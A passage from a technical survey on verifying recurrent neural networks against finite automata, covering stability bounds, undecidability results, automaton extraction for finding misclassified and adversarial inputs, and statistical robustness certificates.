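Since 0.02 is not 0, small unwanted signals from several neurons could add up and grow over a long string. Omlin and Giles bound them by assuming the worst case at every step. Let $D$ be the largest number of states from which one symbol leads to the same next state. If $H$ is large enough, the low signals can never exceed the smallest solution $x$ of

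$$x = \frac{1}{1+e^{(H/2)(1-2Dx)}}.$$

The equation then has three solutions. The lowest and highest are stable, meaning repeated updates pull nearby values towards them. If $H$ is too small, only one solution remains, at 0.5 or above, so the low signals may drift upwards until they no longer encode the network's state correctly.

Under their formula, $H$ must exceed 4 when $D = 1$, about 8.4 when $D = 3$, about 11.5 when $D = 10$ and about 16.9 when $D = 100$. Grammar 4 has $D = 3$ because all three of its accepting states lead to the same state on the symbol 1.

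The stability theorem also requires the high signals to stay high. Write $\ell$ for the upper bound on the low signals and $u$ for the lower bound on the high ones, and let $\ell_0$ and $u_0$ be the unstable solutions that separate low from high in the two cases. The conditions are

$$\ell < \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac12 + \frac{\ell_0}{H}\right), \qquad u > \frac12 + \ell + \frac{u_0}{H},$$

with $H$ large enough for the stable solutions to exist. Under a similar bound for the output neuron, the network accepts exactly the same strings as the automaton, whatever their length.

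Omlin and Giles tested the construction on a random automaton with 100 states, using 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each. The network made fewer errors as $H$ increased, and none once $H$ exceeded 6.3. Their worst-case conditions are often stricter than necessary. In their experience, an $H$ of about 6 is enough for random automata of any size, but automata in which many states lead to the same one need a larger $H$.

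The theorem proves that networks equivalent to an automaton exist, but most trained networks don't have this form. The two-unit network that Blair and Pollack trained on grammar 4 follows a four-state automaton, so it cannot have one neuron per state. Omlin and Giles extend their analysis to networks whose unprogrammed weights are all random numbers between $-W$ and $W$, provided $W$ is small enough. A network that started from such a design and changed little in training could still satisfy their conditions.

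By contrast, Omlin and Giles report that networks trained from scratch become less accurate on long strings because their hidden states drift away from the values that represent the automaton's states.

Some kinds of training may reduce this drift. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) cites work in which noise in the activation function and regularisation together made the neurons almost binary. Merrill and Tsilivis found that training past the point of perfect accuracy compresses the hidden states. Both effects should make suitable regions easier to find, but we still have to prove the inclusions for each network.

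### What a noisy network can recognise

Casey's 1996 article also claimed that a network with noise in its hidden state can recognise only regular languages. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, found a mistake in his proof. It assumed that a closed and bounded space can contain only finitely many non-overlapping sets with an interior. This is false, because the space between 0 and 1 contains infinitely many such intervals, such as those from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. Casey acknowledged the error and corrected the proof in *Correction to Proof* (1998).

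To see why the claim is true when the noise always has a minimum reach, suppose the hidden state has $d$ components between −1 and 1, and noise can shift each component by any amount up to $\eta$ within that range. After any string, the possible hidden states then fill a box whose sides are at least $\eta$ long. If two strings require different answers after the same continuation, their boxes cannot overlap, because the network could not give both answers from a shared hidden state. At most $(2/\eta)^d$ separate boxes fit, so the network can distinguish at most that many kinds of string. For $d = 20$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the limit is about $10^{26}$ automaton states.

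Maass and Orponen proved a more general theorem that any language a network recognises, even with some errors, is regular under three main conditions. The hidden states must stay within a bounded space. The noise must have a probability density that varies continuously, except possibly at boundaries between finitely many parts of the space. The network must classify *every* string correctly with probability at least $\frac12 + \rho$, for some fixed margin $\rho > 0$.

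Conversely, they proved that every regular language over two symbols has a recurrent network that recognises it without errors, as long as the noise never shifts a component by more than a certain amount. The one-unit network for grammar 1 is a simple example, with a noise limit of 0.09.

The limit on the size of the noise is essential. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag studied Gaussian noise, which is usually small but can occasionally be very large. They proved that no recurrent network with such noise can recognise even the language of strings that begin with 0, at any fixed level of reliability.

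The reason is that earlier input gradually loses its effect on the network. At each step, with probability at least $c$, the noise sends the network to a hidden state that doesn't depend on the previous one. After $r$ further symbols, everything earlier can change the probability of acceptance by at most $(1-c)^r$. With $c = 0.001$, a network that must be right 90% of the time cannot use input from more than 224 symbols ago.

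Such a network can recognise only languages in which the last few symbols of a long string determine its label. None of the seven Tomita grammars defines such a language. Grammar 4, for instance, rejects 000 followed by a long run of 1s but accepts 111 followed by the same run.

Rounding on an ordinary computer is closer to bounded noise. In the one-unit example, the margin of 0.09 is far larger than the error of 32-bit arithmetic, which is around $10^{-7}$ for numbers of this size. The proof therefore also holds when the network runs on such a computer.

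The main obstacle to verification is the condition that the network classify every string reliably. Proving that a trained network meets this condition would show that its language is regular, but an analyst would still have to find out which regular language it is.

### Equivalence that no algorithm can decide

Proofs by regions succeed for some networks, but Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that no algorithm can decide, for every network in an important class and every automaton, whether the two are equivalent.

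Their networks are language models, which give probabilities instead of a yes or no. After each symbol, the model assigns a probability to every possible next symbol and to the end of the string. The weight of a string is the product of the probabilities assigned to each of its symbols and to its end. A weighted automaton also assigns weights to strings but has only finitely many states. The networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

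The proof starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Marzouk and de la Higuera turn this question into one about a network and an automaton:

1. Take any program and its input. By a construction of Siegelmann and Sontag, a recurrent network can run the program inside its hidden units, one step per update. It keeps the program's memory in two stacks, each encoded as the base-4 digits of a single number. One further unit, the halting unit, stays at 0 until the program stops, when it becomes 1.
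2. Let the alphabet contain only the symbol $a$. The score for another $a$ is the value of the halting unit, and the score for ending the string is always 0.
3. While the program is running, both scores are 0, so each option has probability 1/2. When the program stops, the scores are 1 and 0. The model turns scores into probabilities with powers of 2, so the probability of another $a$ rises to $2/(2+1) = 2/3$.
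4. Compare the network with a one-state automaton that always gives both options probability 1/2. Its weight for a string of $n$ $a$'s is $1/2^{n+1}$. The network gives the same weight to every string exactly when the program never stops.

An algorithm that decides equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem. No algorithm can compute a distance between such networks and automata either, because a distance of 0 would mean the two are equivalent.

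A language model can also serve as a classifier by accepting every string whose weight is at least some threshold $c$. The accepted strings form its cut language. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that no algorithm can decide whether a cut language shares any string with the language of a given finite automaton. Their proof uses the automaton that accepts every string, so the question becomes whether any string reaches the threshold, which Chen and colleagues had already proved undecidable.

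Marzouk and de la Higuera list as an open problem whether an algorithm can decide if a cut language *equals* the language of a finite automaton. For ReLU networks, their own result appears to rule this out. They have shown that no algorithm can decide whether a cut language is empty, and a cut language is empty exactly when it equals the language of the automaton that rejects everything.

Cut languages differ greatly from the classifiers in the robustness experiments. The weights of all strings add up to at most 1, so at most $1/c$ strings can reach a threshold $c$, or 100 strings when $c = 0.01$. Every cut language with a positive threshold is therefore finite, and hence regular. The problem is undecidable only because no algorithm can determine in general whether it has found all the accepted strings.

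One can use the halting unit to prove a similar result about the robustness of ordinary classifiers. Suppose that the correct rule is to accept every string, and that the network rejects a string if the halting unit is 1 after the last symbol. If the program never stops, the network classifies every string correctly and has no adversarial samples. If the program stops at step $T$, the network accepts all strings of length $T-1$ and rejects all strings of length $T$. Inserting one symbol into a string of length $T-1$ then gives an adversarial sample. So no algorithm can decide, for every ReLU network, whether some string has an adversarial sample at edit distance 1.

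Undecidability rules out a method that works for every network, but a proof may still exist for a particular one, as the one-unit example shows. The reduction needs exact arithmetic. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, enough for about a dozen base-4 stack digits, and a program may need far more memory. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove their result only for ReLU networks and leave the equivalence problem open for sigmoid and tanh networks.

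### Hardness when the strings are short

If the strings have a maximum length $m$, an algorithm can compare the network and the automaton on every string. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that this bounded problem is still EXP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. They use the same construction as before, with a program that has $m$ steps to stop.

This result depends on measuring the problem's size with the limit $m$ written in binary, so that a limit of a million takes only 20 digits. The proof uses an alphabet with a single symbol, so there are only $m+1$ strings to check. If $m$ is 200, a computer could run the network on all 201 strings almost instantly. The theorem therefore doesn't show that short strings are hard to check.

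Their other hardness result concerns the largest difference between the weights a network and an automaton give to the same string. For *consistent* models, whose weights add up to exactly 1, an algorithm can decide whether this difference exceeds a positive threshold $c$. It compares the two weights of each string, one string at a time, until the checked strings account for at least $1-c$ of each model's total weight. The remaining strings have too little weight to differ by more than $c$.

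With a limit on string length, the same question is NP-hard. The proof encodes a logical formula in the automaton, so that each string of $n$ bits represents an assignment of true or false to the formula's $n$ variables. The difference in weight between the two models grows with the number of clauses the assignment satisfies, and exceeds a certain threshold only if some assignment satisfies them all.

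The network in this proof ignores everything it has read and always gives the same probabilities, for example 0.4 for each of two symbols and 0.2 for the end of the string. Marzouk and de la Higuera point out that the result therefore extends to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with only a few bits of precision. The difficulty comes from the automaton, which can follow many paths for the same string, whereas the deterministic automata that researchers extract from string classifiers follow only one.

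A robustness check can still be hard because of the network. Given a Boolean formula in conjunctive normal form, one can build a recurrent network that reads an assignment bit by bit, records which clauses the assignment has satisfied, and accepts if and only if it satisfies them all. Suppose the correct rule is to reject everything, and let $x$ be an assignment of length $n$ that fails the first clause. The network has an adversarial sample within Hamming distance $n$ of $x$ exactly when the formula has a solution, so deciding whether such a sample exists is NP-hard.

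### One string, all strings and finite precision

Checking robustness for one string and one radius is decidable because the neighbourhood is finite. But no general algorithm can provide a guarantee for all strings, such as a guarantee that a surrogate matches its network on every string.

If an analyst proves that a particular network matches its extracted automaton, for instance by regions, the shortest-path method gives the network's exact maximal tolerable perturbation at any string. The analyst doesn't need to run the network on the neighbouring strings.

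Finite precision makes the general question decidable in principle. A network with 100 hidden units of 32 bits each stores 3,200 bits, so it has at most $2^{3200}$ hidden states, or about $10^{963}$. It is therefore a finite automaton itself, and standard algorithms can compare it with another one. If two automata with $p$ and $q$ states accept different languages, then some string with fewer than $p + q$ symbols is accepted by only one of them. For this network the bound is so large that no computer could check every string up to that length.

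Smaller state spaces are manageable. Blair and Pollack's 500 by 500 grid has 250,000 points, and if a network ran on such a grid, their procedure would give its exact automaton. Zeng and colleagues, whom Kolen mentions, trained a network with a smooth activation function but used a step function for its hidden states. Each unit then has only two possible values, so a network with 20 units has about a million hidden states, few enough for a complete search. Kolen objects that algorithms such as L* can already learn regular languages without a network, which is reasonable if the goal is an automaton, but less so if someone needs a network they can verify.

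For networks with ordinary 32-bit units, a search could still finish if the network visits only a few hidden states. Otherwise the proof has to handle many states at a time, as the proof by regions does. In the one-unit example, each region contains about 2.5 million 32-bit numbers, and four inclusions cover all of them.

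## Using extraction to find adversarial inputs

An analyst who can't prove that an automaton matches its network can still use the automaton to look for the network's mistakes. This is easier because the analyst can check a suspected mistake by running the network on the string, as long as the correct label is known. Weiss and colleagues designed their 2018 method to extract accurate automata, but it also exposed errors in networks that had passed every test.

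### How two automata produce a counterexample

L* needs a teacher that can compare a proposed automaton with the network. Weiss and colleagues' teacher builds a second, coarser automaton by dividing the space of hidden vectors into regions and treating each region as a state. It then compares the two automata as follows:

1. Begin with a single region that contains every hidden vector.
2. Read strings into the network and the proposed automaton side by side, shortest strings first. For each region, note which state of the proposed automaton goes with it. Extend strings from each region only once.
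3. If the network and the proposed automaton classify a string differently, return it to L* as a counterexample.
4. If two strings $w_1$ and $w_2$ lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed automaton, find an ending $s$ that the proposed automaton accepts after one of them and rejects after the other. Run the network on $w_1s$ and $w_2s$. If the network contradicts the proposed automaton on either, return that string as a counterexample. Otherwise the region is too coarse, so split it and start again from step 2.
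5. If no conflict remains, accept the proposed automaton.

An ending $s$ always exists in step 4 because L* proposes only automata in which no two states are equivalent.

Suppose a network has learned grammar 2, `(10)*`, and L* proposes the two-state automaton that accepts only the empty string. The empty string and 0 lead to the same region but different states of the automaton. The network accepts the empty string and rejects 0, as the automaton does, so the teacher splits the region. If the hidden vectors after 0 and after 1 still share a region, the teacher extends only 0, so it never tries 10 and accepts the wrong automaton. If the two vectors are in different regions, the teacher also extends 1, finds that the network accepts 10, and returns 10 to L*.

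To avoid stopping too early, Weiss and colleagues make the first split along the ten coordinates in which the conflicting vectors differ most, which gives up to 1,024 regions. They also give the teacher one accepted and one rejected string to try on every proposed automaton. Each later split adds one region, with a boundary that a support vector machine (a standard classifier) draws around a single hidden vector. The teacher returns the shortest counterexample it has, because long ones often made the L* automaton grow very large without making it more accurate.

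In *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud replace the support vector machine with a flat boundary halfway between the two conflicting vectors. This reduced the extraction time for an LSTM trained on grammar 3 from 8.1 to 3.4 seconds.

### Errors in networks with perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues' method extracted the correct automaton from each of their seven Tomita networks in under two seconds. It also found errors in networks for four harder languages, even though all four networks classified their training data perfectly. The networks for the last three languages in the table also classified 2,000 test strings perfectly.

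| Language | Network | Training strings | Counterexamples found | Network errors among them | Example of an error | Seconds to find the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| balanced brackets with letters in between | GRU | 44,697 | 10 | at least 1 | nested brackets that do not balance | 10.7 |
| simple email addresses | LSTM | 40,000 | 7 | 3 | `25.net` | 1.6 |
| 1s, then 2s and so on up to 5s, with letters in between | LSTM | 20,000 | 14 | 5 | `aca11` | 85.4 |
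| lists in square brackets | GRU | 20,000 | 13 | 8 | `[S,,` | 8.6 |

Not every counterexample is an error of the network. For example, the network correctly rejected `9s.not`, so there the proposed automaton was wrong.

In each example, the network accepted a string it should have rejected. The email network accepted `25.net`, `5x.nem` and `2hs.net`, none of which contains an @. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a 134-state automaton for this network, but the automaton's accuracy on the training set was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

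They also ran L* with a simpler teacher that tested each proposed automaton on random strings, up to 1,000 of each length. In 400 seconds, this teacher found only two counterexamples for the GRU trained on brackets, and the network had classified both correctly. For the email network, it found none beyond the string it had been given. With 38 possible characters, only about one random string in two million ends in `.net`, so random strings rarely resemble an address.

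Random strings are a weak baseline. Altering valid addresses would produce more plausible strings, and Weiss and colleagues created the rejected strings in their test set this way, but the network also classified all 1,000 of those correctly. The extraction method seems to have done better because it used the network's hidden states to choose which strings to test.

### Refuting is easier than certifying

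Because one run of the network can confirm an error, even an inaccurate automaton can be useful.

Each suspected error found using the automaton needs checking. Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained an LSTM to accept strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. The network misclassified at most about 1% of the test strings, while the automaton they extracted within their ten-second limit misclassified about 32%. If an analyst treated every string that the automaton misclassified as a suspected error of the network, at most about one suspicion in 30 would be correct.

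Finding no errors is much weaker evidence, because the result can depend on when the search stops. For the LSTM for strings of 1s to 5s, L* proposed the correct automaton for the language after 9.5 seconds, but the teacher needed another 85.4 seconds to find that the network also accepts `aca11`. With a time limit of 90 seconds, the extraction would have returned the correct automaton and no sign of an error.

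Even without a time limit, the teacher can stop too early. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from 54 networks trained on random regular languages. For one LSTM, whose target language needs an automaton with five states, the teacher accepted one with only two. Judging by the averages they report, this automaton agreed with the network on only about 79% of strings of length 10.

Some networks must make errors even though the search found none. Weiss and colleagues also trained an LSTM on balanced brackets, and all but the first of its nine counterexamples were balanced strings that the network correctly accepted. But a network with finite precision is a finite automaton, so the LSTM can't recognise balanced brackets at every depth and must misclassify some string, perhaps a very long one.

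### Errors outside the strings that extraction tries

Some extraction methods miss errors because they never run the network on certain strings. One such method, VPL*, extracts grammars for languages with nested brackets. It runs the network only on strings whose brackets match and records all other strings as rejected.

To find out what this leaves out, da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, also ran the network on the mismatched strings that came up during learning. They tested a transformer trained to recognise balanced strings of a single kind of bracket. With VPL*'s learning procedure unchanged, the transformer accepted 33 of 78 mismatched strings. They then let the learner use these answers, which led it to try many more mismatched strings, and the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001 (79%). Some of these tests may have repeated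 a string, because the learner works with trees and different trees can represent the same string.

The grammar that VPL* extracted from this transformer was nevertheless exactly the correct one for balanced brackets.

As a check, da Silva and Yovine applied the method to 15 targets that reject all mismatched strings by construction, and none of the 24,228 tests produced a false alarm. They describe an accepted mismatched string as "hard evidence" against the hypothesis that the network follows such a grammar, and finding none as weaker evidence for it. The learner's progress determines which strings it tries, so the results don't give a statistical bound on how often the network accepts mismatched strings.

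### From an error to an adversarial sample

Weiss and colleagues call the misclassified strings "adversarial inputs", but a misclassified string is not necessarily an adversarial sample near a given string. The correct label for `25.net` is "reject", so it can't be an adversarial sample for any valid email address, at any distance, but only for another invalid string that the network correctly rejects.

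The counterexamples from the email network include such a pair. The network correctly rejected `@cp.net` and wrongly accepted `2hs.net`, which is three substitutions away. The maximal tolerable perturbation at `@cp.net` is therefore at most 2.

We can go further by making the three changes one at a time:

`@cp.net` → `2cp.net` → `2hp.net` → `2hs.net`

All four strings are invalid, because the first starts with @ and the others contain no @. The network rejects the first and accepts the last, so the first string it accepts in the sequence is an adversarial sample at distance 1 from the string before it. Running the network on the two middle strings would show which string that is.

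The same approach works whenever a misclassified string can be turned into a correctly classified one through single edits that don't change the correct label. It therefore doesn't work for strings that grammar 5 accepts.

If the analyst wants to test one particular string, it makes more sense to search near it, for example with the shortest-path method, which finds the closest string that the extracted automaton misclassifies. If the network classifies that closest string correctly, L* can use it as a counterexample to improve the automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues similarly alternate between learning and checking, and report that this finds misclassified inputs faster than random sampling or checking a finished automaton.

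### Generating adversarial sequences with a weighted automaton

*Efficient Adversarial Sequence Generation for RNN with Symbolic Weighted Finite Automata* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2022) starts from a given sequence and searches for small changes that fool the network. The sequences consist of numbers, such as a car's successive positions. In a symbolic weighted automaton, each transition has a function that turns the current input into a weight, so the automaton can handle infinitely many inputs.

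To build the automaton, Ma and colleagues group hidden states by their most likely labels and the network's confidence in those labels. They also divide the range of input values into equal blocks, each no wider than the average change between successive values in the data. This limit is meant to keep the perturbations too small for people to notice.

The attack has four steps:

1. Replace each value in the sequence with its block.
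2. Run the automaton and look for points where all its weights become zero. Ma and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the input has gone beyond what the automaton can generalise to.
3. Move the values at those points by one, two or three blocks, towards blocks that are rare in the data. Keep a changed sequence if it brings the automaton's weights to zero.
4. Choose random values from the new blocks to obtain an ordinary numerical sequence.

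When the automaton's weights for a sequence are all zero, it makes no prediction. Ma and colleagues observed in their experiments that such sequences fool the network more easily, and they use this to decide where to search for adversarial inputs. The automaton doesn't predict which wrong label the network will give.

They tested the attack on an LSTM that classifies simulated car trajectories as turning left, going straight or turning right. The network was 97% accurate on test data, and the automaton was 79% accurate. The table compares the attack with NewtonFool, the most successful of the three existing attacks they tried.

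| Size of perturbation | Success rate, automaton | Success rate, NewtonFool | Seconds, automaton | Seconds, NewtonFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 20.52% | 11.33% | 39.94 | 42.25 |
| 2 units | 34.36% | 17.66% | 20.42 | 26.85 |
| 3 units | 53.72% | 25.23% | 18.55 | 26.70 |

With three units, the automaton-based attack succeeded more than twice as often and was 1.44 times as fast. The other two attacks, FGSM and PGD, follow the network's gradients. Even with ten units, FGSM succeeded in only 21.66% of cases and PGD in only 3.8%.

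These comparisons have some weaknesses. The times leave out the 421.5 seconds it took to extract the automaton. Ma and colleagues argue that this time becomes negligible if the automaton is used often enough. At three units the attack saves about eight seconds, so it would have to run about 52 times to make up for the extraction. The size of a unit also differs between the attacks: it is 0.01 for NewtonFool and 0.006 for FGSM and PGD, and they give no figure for their own attack on this dataset.

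There is also no oracle to give the correct labels for the changed trajectories. Ma and colleagues assume that a small change preserves the correct label, as researchers usually do for images. This is reasonable for a clear left turn, but less so for a trajectory that is almost straight.

*DeepCover* (2024) uses an extracted state machine to predict errors instead of causing them. It records how each input moves through the machine's states, and a tree-based model trained on these records estimates the probability that the network will misclassify the input. The method was tested on handwritten digits and spoken commands. In *DeepSeer* (2023), a person does the searching, using a diagram that shows each cluster of similar hidden states as a single state.

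## Statistical certificates from a learned automaton

The teacher that Weiss and colleagues built for L* can accept a wrong automaton and gives no estimate of the errors it missed. *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) instead tests the proposed automaton on randomly drawn strings, which yields a statistical guarantee. Khmelnitsky and colleagues used such guarantees to certify robustness. Their certificate's implications for a particular string depend on how the random strings are drawn.

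### Replacing the equivalence query with a sample

Each time L* proposes an automaton, the teacher runs it and the network on a random sample of strings, and accepts it if the two agree on all of them. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the sample size for the $i$-th proposal as

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(i \ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

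where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated rate of disagreement and $\delta$ is the tolerated risk of accepting an automaton that exceeds it. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the first proposal needs 530 strings, and each later one needs about 69 more than the one before.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that the automaton and the network disagree on a random string with probability greater than $\varepsilon$. The chance that all $\mu_i$ draws miss the disagreement is then less than

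$$(1-\varepsilon)^{\mu_i} \le e^{-\varepsilon\mu_i} = \frac{\delta}{2^i}.$$

Each new proposal is another chance to accept a bad automaton, but the risk halves each time, so the total risk over all proposals stays below $\delta$.

Because L* may never finish on a network whose language isn't regular, Mayr and Yovine's version, Bounded-L*, stops once the automaton reaches a set number of states, even if it still disagrees with the network. Mayr and colleagues later worked out what the sample shows in that case. If the last automaton disagreed with the network on $k$ of $\mu$ strings, the bound on the error rate rises from $\varepsilon$ to at most

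$$\frac{\mu\varepsilon + \ln\binom{\mu}{k}}{\mu - k},$$

taking for $\mu$ the size of the first sample, which gives the largest value. One disagreement in 530 raises the bound from 1% to about 2.2%, and five raise it to about 6.1%.

### Learning only the errors

We can use an automaton with such a guarantee to check a property of the network. Let $R$ be the set of strings the network accepts and $A$ the set it is allowed to accept. The obvious method is to extract an automaton and then check whether it accepts any string outside $A$. If it does not, then with confidence $1-\delta$, the probability that a random string is in $R$ but not in $A$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

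If the automaton violates the property, the network may still satisfy it. Mayr and colleagues trained an LSTM on sequences of actions from a cruise control system, in which the driver may brake only after accelerating and must accelerate again before the next braking. They extracted seven automata from the network, and five of them violated this rule. But the network rejected every counterexample the check produced. The researchers then generated two million more strings from each of the five automata, and the network accepted none that broke the rule.

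In *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Visca and Yovine avoid false alarms by learning an automaton for only the errors, the strings in $R$ but not in $A$. To answer a membership query, the teacher runs the network on the string and checks whether the property allows it. The property can therefore be anything a program can check one string at a time, including a context-free grammar or another network. If the learned automaton accepts at least one string, at least one query must have found a real error.

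Mayr and colleagues tested this method on a network with known faults. They planted forbidden sequences in the training data for a model of an online shop, and the trained network scored 100% on its test set. The method found that the network accepted a sequence in which a customer opens a session, lists the products and buys from an empty cart. On average, it took less than four seconds to find the first violation of the rule against buying from an empty cart.

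A verdict that the property holds is weaker evidence, because it is little more than the result of a random test. As long as every query has a negative answer, L* proposes an automaton that accepts nothing, and only the random sample can show that this automaton is wrong. For the cruise control network, at $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the whole check took about 4 milliseconds.

### Property-directed verification

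Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, learn an automaton for the network itself, but check it against the property after every proposal. The article extends their earlier conference paper, *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*. If $H$ is the set of strings that the proposed automaton accepts, the method works as follows:

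1. L* runs the network on some strings and proposes an automaton.
2. A standard algorithm checks whether $H$ contains a string outside $A$.
3. If it does, run the network on that string. If the network accepts it, report an error and stop. Otherwise, give the string to L* as a counterexample and return to step 1.
4. If $H$ lies entirely within $A$, draw random strings and look for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. If there is one, give it to L* and return to step 1. If there is none, report that the property is satisfied.

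Their Theorem 2 covers both outcomes. A reported error is always real, because the network has accepted the string. If the method reports that the property is satisfied, then with confidence at least $1-\gamma$,

$$\Pr(R \setminus A) < \varepsilon,$$

where $R \setminus A$ is the set of strings in $R$ but not in $A$. The proof takes one step. Since $H$ lies within $A$, any string outside $A$ is also outside $H$. Every error of the network is therefore a string that the network accepts and the automaton rejects, and the random test has bounded the probability of those. As with Bounded-L* before its limit on states, nothing ensures that the method will finish.

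The method needs only the network's answers, so it works even when the weights are secret. It also handles properties of strings of any length, such as the requirement that a network that recognises XML documents accept only texts in which every opening tag has a closing tag somewhere after it. Khmelnitsky and colleagues contrast this with earlier exact methods that verify a recurrent network only over a limited number of steps.

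### Results on random specifications

To compare the method with simpler ones, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random automata with up to 30 states over five symbols, and trained an LSTM on each until its training accuracy exceeded 95%. They then made 138 looser specifications by turning some of each automaton's rejecting states into accepting ones. A network violates a specification if it accepts a string that the looser automaton rejects. Each method had ten minutes per specification, with $\varepsilon = \gamma = 0.0005$.

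| Method | Specifications with an error found | Average time | Average length of the errors | Average number of network runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling only | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extraction first, then checking | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed verification | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Checking early explains the large gap between the last two rows. A crude automaton is often enough to point to an error, and a precise one takes far longer to learn. The final automaton averaged 26 states with the property-directed method and 319 with extraction first.

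The automaton can also help find many errors from a single one. In one case the network wrongly accepted `abcee`, and the first four symbols formed a loop in the automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times before the final `e`, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting string. To automate this, they ran the learned automaton and the specification side by side and looked for loops that returned both to the states where the loop began. If repeating a loop between 1 and 100 times gave more than 20 errors, they called it a "faulty flow". They found one for 81 of the 109 errors. Random sampling can't do this because it produces isolated strings and doesn't show which part to repeat.

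They also trained seven networks to recognise contact sequences, chains of people who met in an order that could have passed an infection along. The specification allowed any chain of people who had met, whatever the order. The property-directed method found an error of length 2 in every network, taking 0.41 seconds on average. Sampling took 0.48 seconds, and extracting an automaton first and then checking it took almost 11 minutes.

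Khmelnitsky and colleagues value such short errors because they show directly which two people the network wrongly treats as having met. The errors found by sampling averaged about 13 symbols, mostly because one had 71; the other six had at most seven. Valid training sequences had 5 to 15 people, so an error of length 2 may be weak evidence of how the network handles sequences of the length it was meant for.

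### Errors behind a satisfied property

In the test with 138 specifications, sampling found an error for at least 13 specifications where the property-directed method found none. The property-directed runs averaged 21 seconds, so at most four of the 138 can have lasted ten minutes, assuming that the average includes runs that timed out. The method therefore certified a network as satisfying the property on at least nine specifications where sampling found a violation.

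This is consistent with the theorem, which allows errors with a total probability below 0.0005. It also shows how the certificate behaves in practice on networks that have errors.

### How many strings to draw

The speed comparison also depends on two different formulas for the sample size. For random sampling, Khmelnitsky and colleagues use

$$\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can be from the true one. For the other two methods they use the formula of Mayr and colleagues, with $\gamma$ in place of $\delta$.

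| $\varepsilon = \gamma$ | Hoeffding formula | Other formula, first proposal | Other formula, tenth proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26,492 | 530 | 1,154 |
| 0.0005 | 16.6 million | 16,588 | 29,065 |

The Hoeffding formula requires $1/(2\varepsilon)$ times as many strings as the other formula does at the first proposal. It is meant for the harder problem of estimating an unknown error rate to within $\varepsilon$, whatever the sample contains. Both methods certify a network only if the sample contains no errors, and the smaller number of strings is enough for that.

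At $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, the larger sample was too big to test within the ten-minute limit. At least 14 of the 16 sampling runs that found no error must have timed out without a verdict, because if three had drawn all 16.6 million strings, the average number of network runs would have been above 350,000, and the reported average is 286,063. The reported averages imply that sampling tested about 3,100 strings per second, so with the formula that gives the smaller sample, it could have issued a certificate in five or six seconds, though it might have found fewer errors by stopping sooner.

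The printed proof for the sampling method swaps $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ in the Hoeffding formula. The two are equal in all the experiments, so the swap did not affect them, but it could mislead someone who copies the formula. For an error rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence, the correct formula gives about 1.8 million strings and the swapped one gives 1,520. A network with an error rate of exactly 0.1% would pass a test on 1,520 strings about 22% of the time.

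The proof of Theorem 2 has another gap. It applies the risk $\gamma$ only to the final random test, although the method may have run several tests and stops at the first one that passes. The formula of Mayr and colleagues accounts for repeated testing by making each sample larger than the last. The gap is harmless with the Hoeffding formula because the sample is much larger than necessary. At $\varepsilon = \gamma = 0.01$, a network with a 1% error rate would pass a single test with probability around $10^{-116}$.

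### A neighbourhood as the specification

To apply the method to robustness, Khmelnitsky and colleagues use a neighbourhood as the specification. Write $N_r(L)$ for the set of all strings within distance $r$ of some string in $L$, where $L$ is a regular set of strings that the network accepts. In their definition, the network is $\varepsilon$-adversarially robust if

$$\Pr(N_r(L) \setminus R) < \varepsilon,$$

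that is, if a random string has a probability below $\varepsilon$ of being in the neighbourhood and rejected by the network.

For both Hamming distance and edit distance, the neighbourhood is a regular language. If $L$ contains a single string, an automaton for its Hamming neighbourhood only has to record how many symbols it has read and how many of them differed from the original. For a binary string of length 50 and a radius of 5, an automaton with at most 307 states describes all 2,369,936 strings in the neighbourhood.

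The method checks that the network accepts nothing outside a permitted set, whereas here the network must accept everything inside the neighbourhood. Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore reverse the network's answers. With a bar for "all strings not in", the condition to check is

$$\overline{R} \subseteq \overline{N_r(L)}.$$

L* now learns the set of strings the network rejects, and the specification is that none of them lies in the neighbourhood. For strings that the network should reject, no reversal is needed, and the condition is $R \subseteq \overline{N_r(L)}$.

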